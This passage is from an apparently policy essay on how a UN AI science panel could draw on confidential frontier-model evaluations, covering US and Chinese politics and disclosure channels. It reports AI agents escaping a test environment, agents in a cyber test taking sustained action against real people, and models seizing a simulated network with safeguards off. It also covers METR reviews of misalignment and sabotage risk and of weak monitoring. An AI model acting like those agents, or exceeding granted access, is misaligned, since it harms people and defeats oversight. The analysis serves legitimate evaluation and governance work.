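The guidance covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out most tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of whether AI helps a person carry out a dangerous task, all of which are important to an assessment of frontier risks. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, although shared interpretation was one of the Network's aims in 2024 and the UN would have to interpret the results it compiled. According to AISI, the members plan to work on agents next.

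There is also no common reporting form yet. Participants in San Diego agreed that evaluators should report each test separately, state their uncertainty and make the main findings clear to non-specialists, but they did not agree on how flexible a report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute has since argued for giving readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use a result, while withholding details that could help someone misuse a model.

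If each institute's report opened with one standard page and was otherwise free-form, the UN Panel could at least set two institutes' results side by side and explain why they differ. The page would list the model and version, the date, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, who or what marked the answers, and the margin of error. Calculating a joint score would also require shared marking criteria and logs, and probably weekly meetings between the teams, as in the first exercise.

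### Countries without an institute

Even if every member filled in such a page, a UN compilation of their reports would leave out most of the world. The Network covers 35 of the UN's 193 member states, counting all 27 EU countries.

Announcing an institute doesn't solve this. The New York Times report lists India among the countries that have formed one. But *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, says the government announced the institute in January 2025 and was still advertising for a director in May 2026. It also argues that no Indian body, public or private, exists solely to test the models that Indians use. If one of the world's largest AI markets is struggling to set up an institute, a system that relied on nearly every country having one would take a long time to start working.

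Regional institutes are a more realistic aim. The Atlantic Council article suggests that regions often make better units than single countries, and points to the Smart Africa AI Council as a beginning. The EU's AI Office, which helped run the hacking tests, shows that a regional body can do such technical work. Other regions would find it hard to copy because they lack the EU's common laws and budget. They could start with something smaller, such as a shared team that tests models in the region's main languages.

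Software is the easiest thing to share. Singapore's testing toolkit, Moonshot, is open source and contains the prompts from the second exercise, so a university in Lima could repeat part of that exercise. France's institute has published advice for evaluators with little money, suggesting that they first identify the decision a test will inform, then run a light version to see whether a fuller one is worthwhile. Even with free tools, though, evaluators have to pay for computing time and for people who can tell a dangerous reply from a clumsy one.

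Secondments would help with the shortage of people. An official from a country without an institute could spend a year at the one in Singapore or London and go home able to commission a test and read the result critically. Being foreign need not rule someone out, since an American leads the British institute's team that tries to break safeguards. Visitors would be harder to include in confidential work. A trained official might also return to a ministry with nothing to test and soon leave for a job at a company.

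The UN Panel wants countries to build capacity too. Its *Preliminary Report* warned that the benefits of AI will not be shared equitably unless governments invest in infrastructure and human capacity, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. The panel also wants assessment to become continuous and to rely more on tests in which a model carries out tasks, Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* reports. This is good advice for the institute in London, but it makes the job more expensive for a new institute with five employees.

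Poorer countries could begin by reporting local harms, which takes neither a laboratory nor access to a model's developer. A central bank could count AI-assisted scams, and a consumer agency could collect complaints about chatbots that give dangerous advice in a local language. For countries that send nothing, Fournier-Tombs suggests that the existing AI observatories at the OECD and UNESCO could monitor risks and pass the data to the UN Panel. The figures would be rough, but some would cover harms that none of the Network's ten members is looking for.

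## The case against a UN role, and whether the process can work without the United States or China

The United States would probably object to even a well-designed UN reporting form, because it doesn't think the UN should do this work at all. Its objection matters more than most because American institutions produce more than half of the world's notable AI models. China supports the UN's efforts, but it tests models outside the Network, and in July 2026 it founded its own AI organisation.

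### The vote of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended for the UN Panel. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. AP (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

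The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said her country objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and was speaking "with sovereignty in mind". She called both the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to AP, she added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she criticised the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

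Six months earlier, the United States had let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote, but it took a harder line within weeks. At a Security Council debate the day before the Global Dialogue's launch in September 2025, it opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In an official statement that year, it called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive".

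### How good the American objections are

The charge of overreach is weak if it means that the UN Panel regulates AI, because the Panel cannot set or even recommend rules. The advice to stick to peace and security also suits the Panel poorly, because the General Assembly barred it from studying military AI, the part of the subject closest to that mission.

A better argument is that a scientific report can steer policy without recommending any. Whoever decides which risks get a chapter influences what governments worry about, and governments discuss the Panel's findings at meetings held to talk about governance. Guterres, who has publicly pressed governments to act on AI risk, recommended the Panel's members, and UN officials run its secretariat. He was free to press governments, but an American official could fairly ask whether he would have been as keen to recommend scientists who thought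 the risks were exaggerated.

Some of the Panel's supporters also want its science to serve a cause. In its statement on the day of the vote, the G77 asked for "impartial" advice "aimed at ensuring fair, equitable, enabling, and inclusive access to AI". Wide access may be an excellent goal, but a panel that aims its advice at a goal is doing more than describing what the research shows. So far the members have resisted this pressure. The co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise their work, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing and meeting summary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

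The worry about authoritarian influence is hard to dismiss entirely, even though the Panel has only two members from China and one from Russia, and three people out of 40 can't control a report. Ukraine supports the Panel but abstained in the General Assembly vote on its members because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine's representative said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone.

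Lovelace's complaint about transparency has some merit too. Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates, but that will not reassure a government that distrusts the UN. Britain, which voted for the Panel, urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The *Preliminary Report* did not set out these procedures. Publishing them in 2027 would answer the American criticism better than promising independence again.

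Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objects for a different reason: he thinks the UN's attention to risk is itself harmful. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said that forums such as the Global Dialogue maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". He fears that AI's promise could go unrealised, as nuclear power's did for decades. In his view, a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also thinks that AI governance "must be local", because people in different places have different needs.

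Kratsios has a point about priorities. Tanner and colleagues write that the consultations before the first Global Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. But in the same speech Kratsios also promoted American AI, announcing loans, a standards initiative and a corps of technical volunteers to help other countries adopt it. A government that accepted the offer would still want to know how safe the technology was, preferably from a source independent of the seller. And if governance is to be local, local officials will need good information more than anyone.

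### What the United States still does

President Trump repeated the American position at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Earlier that day, Guterres had said that the countries leading the technology must share information about emerging safety risks. Not all American companies sided with Trump. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were heading to the UN to ask for oversight.

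The United States has nevertheless kept some contact with the UN's work. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, while some other countries sent heads of state and ministers. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, an attendee's account by Richardson (2026), reports that she called for industry to be a full partner and said that companies often understand AI development better than governments do. The UN Panel would agree that companies often have this advantage, but it considers it a problem.

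Two Americans sit on the Panel in a personal capacity. Vipin Kumar, of the University of Minnesota, works on data mining and high-performance computing. Martha Palmer, who has retired from the University of Colorado, studies how computers can capture the meaning of words in complex sentences. Neither is there to pass on what American testers know about frontier models.

The people with this knowledge work at CAISI, the American institute. The United States remains a member of the Network but took part in only the first of the Network's three joint testing exercises. It also has its own access to new models, through testing agreements with leading developers and a June 2026 executive order on voluntary access before release.

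American officials are more open to cooperation on specific dangers. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure, deepfakes and the identification of "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The administration had not yet decided how to cooperate. Identifying real-world harms is a large part of a scientific assessment, so American technical staff might be able to contribute on hacking or deepfakes long before their government could support anything labelled "governance".

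Such cooperation is more likely in groups that the United States leads. In June, it hosted a summit where it and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Groups like this can share information among friendly countries, but they can't give China or most of the developing world a reason to trust that information.

### China's position

China voted for the Panel's members, and in July its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke about bridging divides in AI at the Global Dialogue (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). China risks little by giving this support, since the Panel can't demand anything from Chinese companies either, and the support makes China look good next to a hostile United States.

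Ten days later, on 16 July, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization a year earlier. The founding members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, committed to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

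President Xi Jinping presented the new intergovernmental organization for AI cooperation as an answer to the call of the global South, KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. He offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars and asked for AI to stay under human control. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that he also objected to governments stretching national security to cover AI, and linked the remark to American limits on exports of advanced technology to China.

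It isn't clear yet whether WAICO will compete with the UN. None of its announced aims is to write scientific assessments. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had launched in 2023, so he evidently didn't see it as a rival. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more of an exercise in optics than a clear commitment. They were speaking anonymously a week after the signing, which is early to judge any organisation. If WAICO later published its own reports on AI risk, its members might have two official accounts to choose from, one of them written under Chinese leadership.

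China also does its testing outside the Network. During a UN-linked summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative that invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and capacity to evaluate models. As described, this resembles the Network's work. If institutes in London and Beijing each develop methods with their own partners, the UN Panel could receive two sets of scores that it can't compare. This happened on a small scale when three cooperating institutes tested the same model.

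Chinese officials pay attention to outside science. Participants in the Brookings discussion said the Safety Report's risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and guide efforts to track those risks. Only the UN Panel has people from both China and the United States. China nominates an adviser to the Safety Report but doesn't belong to the Network, while the United States belongs to the Network but was missing from the Report's 2026 advisory panel.

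### Washington and Beijing talk directly

The US and Chinese governments disagree about the UN, but they have begun to discuss AI safety. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

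Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the White House's preferred name for AI.)

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up the incident channel, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought technical staff at existing safety institutions could run the channel, and that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

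This is probably the best available way for either country to warn the other about a dangerous system. It would do little for other countries, because nothing announced so far obliges the two governments to tell the UN what they learn. A warning about an AI agent loose in a hospital network would be as useful in Jakarta as in Washington or Beijing. The UN Panel could ask for less, such as an annual count of notifications by type of incident, which both governments could provide without revealing a company's secrets.

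### Why both countries matter

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contains two sets of figures that show how much an assessment could lose.

| Location | Notable AI models, 2025 | Share of models | Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 55% | 75% |
| China | 35 | 33% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 13 | 12% | 10% |

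The United States and China together account for 88% of the models and 90% of the computing power. The model count treats modest and frontier systems equally, so it probably understates how concentrated frontier development is. The computing figures are based on where the machines are, regardless of who owns them. Location matters because a government has legal power over data centres on its own soil. The figures leave out any clusters that owners have kept secret.

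The UN Panel can publish without American or Chinese approval. It released a report and a brief in 2026 despite American opposition, and it drew heavily on what American companies had made public. American scientists can keep writing papers that the Panel can cite. But the Panel can't get unpublished evidence about unreleased models, which could give other countries time to prepare, without some American cooperation. The White House showed in its dispute with the British institute that it can stop developers from sharing such models abroad. It could also stop them from sharing models with the UN, regardless of what Amodei and Altman prefer.

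Without China, the Panel would know less about how Chinese developers test their models and about incidents inside China. Its report would also look more Western, and WAICO's members might then doubt it for the same reasons Washington does now. Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances. They expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

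### Relying on the British and European institutes

Suppose an American company finds that one of its unreleased models can shut down a hospital's computer network. The British institute might hear about this early, and it has the staff to check the finding. But if the White House told the company not to share the model abroad, neither the institute nor the UN would learn anything.

The EU can make rules for anyone who sells in its large market. The UN Panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents. But the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, and incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. The reporting duty also wouldn't apply to a company that kept a model capable of disabling hospitals for internal use, because the company wouldn't have sold it.

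Neither institute has an obvious way to see a Chinese company's unreleased models. Trust would also be a problem, even if the testing were excellent. Many developing countries supported the UN Panel so that they would no longer depend on a few rich countries for their understanding of AI. A report based mainly on tests in London and Brussels would leave them just as dependent, even if the UN published it.

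### Relying on models that anyone can test

The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish them, so anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run it, change it and study its internal activations. Once a tester has downloaded the model, no government can take it away. A university in Nairobi can also repeat a test done in Singapore, and a result that others can check this way suits a public report far better than one that readers have to take on trust.

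Open-weight models are worth testing for their own sake. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, their developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because other people can retrain the models for malicious purposes. Testing a retrained model therefore shows what a criminal might have access to. Chinese developers have released many open-weight models, so testing them would cover part of Chinese AI without the Chinese government's help.

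It would miss the hospital finding until an open model could do the same thing. If open models trailed the best closed ones by six months, the report would be about as out of date as if it had gone through the IPCC's rounds of comment. Six months is only an illustration, and the delay for a particular dangerous ability could be much shorter or longer.

Testing open models also can't reveal what happens inside a company. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through OpenAI's own systems, and nobody could have discovered that by downloading a different model and testing it elsewhere. The supply of open models isn't guaranteed either. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw Chinese companies moving towards staged releases and a mixture of open and closed models, for commercial reasons. Testers also need computers to run the largest models, but everyone outside the United States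 and China shares 10% of the power in the leading clusters.

### Relying on scientists to talk to each other

Scientists can cooperate when their governments won't. The UN Panel already works this way, and four of its members come from the United States and China. Chinese law uses the Safety Report's categories, which suggests that ideas from such work can reach officials without a treaty or even a meeting between ministers. Researchers could also agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, or publish joint tests of open models, which would help reduce the risk of two incompatible sets of scores.

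But the scientists don't own most of the relevant evidence. A researcher who knew about the model that could disable a hospital would probably owe the company a duty of confidence, and might need government permission to discuss it with a Chinese colleague. Of the four Panel members, Kumar and Palmer work on data mining and language, Wang Jian specializes in cloud computing, and Song Haitao is a dean and the head of an AI research institute in Shanghai. They can judge other people's evidence, but their appointment doesn't give them access to a frontier developer's test results.

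Informal channels also favour people who already know each other and can travel. According to Richardson, African delegates in Geneva complained that high rates of visa refusal kept their experts out of international discussions. Video calls would help with the travel problem, but not with that of an American and a Chinese scientist who had agreed on the best way to run a test and were not allowed to share the results with each other.

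## Can confidential findings about frontier models support a public report?

An American scientist who is not allowed to share a test result with a Chinese colleague cannot put it in a UN report either. The UN Panel can use only existing research, and the Safety Report only published sources, so neither can use findings that institutes or companies keep confidential. How much this matters depends on how much the confidential evidence would change what they write.

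### What the institutes can see

Outside scientists can use a released model much as a paying customer does, with its safeguards on. Institute staff can test models before release or without safeguards, and can question the people who built them. AISI, the British institute, says it has also attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally.

This kind of access can change a conclusion. In 2025 OpenAI gave the American institute, CAISI, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that this helped the testers understand how the system was built. They later found two previously unknown security flaws in the released product and at first thought that no attacker could use them. After more work, they found an exploit that succeeded about half the time. A team that knew less about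 the design might have stopped at the first conclusion.

The British and American institutes get access to models through voluntary agreements with major developers, who can legally refuse. Britain's AISI extended its collaboration with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to major new models before and after release. It signed more in May 2026. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, keeps access before release voluntary.

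Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If those don't settle whether the provider is complying, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access to the model, including the source code, and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

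The same law obliges officials to protect trade secrets and source code. They may pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The UN Panel isn't a regulator, so this exception doesn't seem to cover it. Although the EU has the strongest right to inspect models, it would probably have the most difficulty sharing its findings with the UN.

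### Who can publish and who can end access

The institutes have been able to publish findings under the voluntary agreements. AISI and its American counterpart released joint reports on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI published this unfavourable finding despite depending on OpenAI's goodwill.

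Outsiders can't tell how many results stayed unpublished. If an institute reports on five tests, readers need to know whether it ran five or fifty, and whether it left out alarming results or dull ones. The institutes could publish a yearly count of tests by subject, including those they didn't report. This would reveal no secrets and would help a UN author judge how selective the published results are.

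A developer can end voluntary access, and its government can press it to do so. The United States wanted to make sure models were secure before developers shared them with partners, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Earlier in 2026, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that in September Anthropic declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

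On 12 October, the day after news broke that the White House had reversed its request, the British government announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). Narayan, the AI minister, named only one of the models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he was confident of further access but said anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

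An institute can also interrupt its own work. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, using internet access the testers had given them. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most testing around the start of October: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them. A developer would be right to ask about the incident before handing over an unreleased model. AISI also deserves credit for publishing an account of its own failure, because scientists who base an assessment on institute research need to know about failures at the institutes too.

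### From a test to a sentence in a UN report

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports a result that began as privileged evidence. Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped design it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review its defences. The builders did not plant a way to break in.

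Each model had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. The testers gave it the objective and no other help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours. An unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. In April, the best result on AISI's easier network was three successes in ten attempts, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

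A UN author would then have to read the conditions, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out:

- The models' safeguards against cyber misuse were off.
- Automated protection was running on the network's computers, but no person or AI was watching for an attack or responding to one.
- One of Windows's built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
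- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, according to AISI, the error meant the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". Internet access was off throughout. The next version will test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

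The author could safely write: "In British government tests in 2026, two AI models took control of a simulated company network without human help in all 23 completed runs. Their safeguards were off, they started with access to internal systems, and nobody was defending the network." The author could add that an older model had failed the same test, which is good evidence of rapid progress at one company.

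Even "all 23" needs some care. If a model's true success rate on this network is $p$, the chance of 12 successes in 12 independent runs is $p^{12}$. That chance drops below 5% only when

$$p < 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78,$$

so GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score is compatible with a model that would fail about one run in five.

The author could not write that AI can now break into any well-protected company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against this reading and said the test provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it has not yet run the test on other companies' models. The result also doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the product. OpenAI says AISI tested a pre-release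 version and that the released model has stricter safeguards.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes the models can probably do more than it has shared. That is reasonable, since a larger budget or better tools might improve the models' results. But it would be wrong to treat the findings as a floor for the danger to a real company, because the setup error and the absence of defenders made the task easier. A UN author could report AISI's belief as the opinion of people who watched the models work, but not as a finding.

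Working from news reports would introduce mistakes. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* says GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in 5 hours and 18 minutes for $50. That must have been an unusually quick run, because the median time was almost three times as long and the median cost more than three times as high. Mathur's article describes Zero Energy as a weakly defended network, but only the earlier network was weakly defended.

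Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra on its own challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any at the top level. This gives some outside support for the direction of the AISI result, but it doesn't repeat AISI's test. A university could not repeat that test because it couldn't get the model with the safeguards off.

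So readers have to trust AISI on even this published result, but it has still been useful. The NCSC used it the day it came out to urge organisations to act, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If a UN Panel had ignored the result because outsiders couldn't reproduce it, the Panel would have given governments less information than British companies could read for free.

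### When the unpublished part changes the conclusion

The Zero Energy report left out attack details with little harm to readers, but leaving out evidence about how a company monitors its own models can do more harm. In October 2026 METR, the non-governmental evaluator that also investigated the OpenAI incident, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of goals that people did not intend.

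METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. But METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A UN author who had only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but the omission still made the company look better, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic let METR see them.

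In other cases the redactions make no difference. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Outside readers cannot tell for themselves whether a redaction is harmless or misleading.

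METR's method for reviewing a report that contains confidential material is simple enough for others to copy. METR received the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, along with other material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's argument and the redactions for the public version, then gives METR's own assessment. Anthropic revised its report during the process, so METR reviewed both drafts and explained how its two reviews differed. METR (2026) promised to publish another review if the final public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

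This works only if the company takes part and gives METR the important documents, because METR can say that a redaction is harmless but can't vouch for a document it never received.

### The unpublished cryptography findings

While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Their joint statement doesn't name the algorithms, and the companies are keeping their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries secret. Governments therefore had to decide in December 2026 how to respond to findings that almost nobody could examine.

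On 3 December, two days before that statement, the NCSC had provided an attestation, in which a body with access vouches for a finding without publishing the evidence. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, that it affected algorithms now in use, and that there was no immediate threat. He wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he said questions about who had made it were "for NSA", the US National Security Agency (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

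This was enough for some purposes. A bank could conclude that it should hurry to replace its older encryption without knowing how the attack worked. The companies also made the claim more credible by spending money to act on it. Both had brought forward the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The public doesn't know whether the NCSC's own mathematicians checked the discovery or accepted the NSA's word for it. If they accepted its word, the NCSC's statement is not independent confirmation. Both agencies also already wanted organisations to replace their encryption, and AI companies gain some prestige when their models make a surprising discovery. None of this makes the discovery doubtful, since two competing companies reported weaknesses, but a reader in Nairobi or Beijing has no way to judge how serious those weaknesses are.

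That week Anthropic also published four papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers read the papers and worked out that the new attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to work against those standards, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Meanwhile, the secret discovery had led to rumours that someone had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption, and there was no paper to settle them.

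A UN author could write that US and British agencies report new weaknesses, found with the help of AI, in encryption now in use. The author could add that the agencies have not named the algorithms and see no immediate threat. Leaving this out would be worse, because an official who read only about the lattice papers might conclude that AI posed no problem for today's encryption.

### Six ways to pass on a finding

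If an institute tested the unreleased model described earlier and confirmed that it can shut down a hospital's computer network, the finding could reach the UN Panel in at least six ways.

| Channel | What the UN Panel gets | What is lost | Whom readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication with details removed | A report without the attack steps | The means to repeat the test | The institute, and whoever chose the cuts |
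| Pooled figures | A total or trend for many models | Which model is dangerous, and how | The institutes' choice of what to count |
| Trusted intermediary | An outside body's opinion of the full evidence | Most of the evidence | The intermediary, and the developer to have shown it everything |
| Attestation by several institutes | A short signed statement | Almost all detail | The institutes to have checked separately |
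| Closed briefing | A full account, for members only | The right to quote it | The members' discretion and judgement |
| Seconded staff | Advice from someone who knows the evidence | Any visible link between evidence and text | The adviser and their home institute |

The institute could publish with details removed by writing a full report, asking the developer and a security agency which details might help an attacker, and releasing the rest. The Canadian institute argued for this kind of selective disclosure in 2026. It works best when the details readers need differ from those an attacker could use, as they often do. Readers need to know the number of attempts and the state of the defences, neither of which would help anyone attack a hospital.

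A developer might call a finding dangerous when it is merely embarrassing. The institute should therefore have the last word on cuts, and list them by type with a reason for each. For example, it could write "We removed the steps of the attack" instead of leaving a black rectangle, so that readers know what kind of information is missing.

Pooled figures work better for reporting trends than for reporting single discoveries. Each institute would count its results in agreed categories, and the Panel would add them up, provided that the tests were comparable. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report drew on research covering more than 30 frontier systems. Pooling does little to protect companies' identities when there are so few of them. If the Panel reported that one of four developers had a model able to disable a hospital, each of the other three would know the model wasn't its own and would have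 only three rivals to suspect. Journalists would probably be able to identify the developer too.

A trusted intermediary would receive the institute's full file, question the testers, and write its own public opinion. METR is the obvious model, but relying on it alone would be unwise because it is American, and the White House could ask developers to stop sharing with it as easily as it asked them to stop sharing with AISI. Intermediaries in two or three countries would be harder to cut off, if developers agreed to work with them.

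For an attestation, the first institute would write down the exact claim. Others would then test the model themselves and sign the same sentence if they agreed. Suppose each institute has a 10% chance of confirming a finding that is actually false. If three institutes make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three confirm it is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. If the second and third merely read the first one's report and believe it, the chance stays at 10%, however many of them sign. An attestation should therefore state whether each signatory ran its own test, examined the records or read a summary. In practice few institutes could do the first of these for an unreleased model.

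Briefing the Panel's members privately would be the quickest channel, but they include people from China and Russia and an executive at Google DeepMind. OpenAI is unlikely to want a competitor's employee to hear about flaws in its unreleased model, and the US government might object to other members hearing about them. Briefing only some members would create two classes of expert on a panel whose appeal is that all countries take part equally.

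The briefed members also couldn't cite what they had heard, but it might affect how confident they sounded. If they wrote that attacks on hospitals were "likely" when the public evidence supported only "possible", readers couldn't find out why.

Seconded staff raise the same problem less visibly. An institute could lend the Panel's small secretariat a tester for a year, as the British and American institutes planned to exchange experts under their April 2024 agreement. The tester would still be bound by confidentiality but could read a draft and advise the authors not to call hospital networks safe. That would prevent errors with little effort, but it would also give one government influence over a UN text. The Panel should therefore publish the names and employers of all seconded staff, and authors should change a sentence only if public evidence supports the change.

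For the hospital finding, the best choice would probably be to publish it without the attack steps, after the developer and hospitals have had time to act. Attestation would be a fallback for cases like the cryptography discovery, where even naming the target might help an attacker. An intermediary makes more sense for evidence about a company's internal safety, such as its monitoring, because an institute may never see that evidence.

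### What nuclear inspectors may disclose

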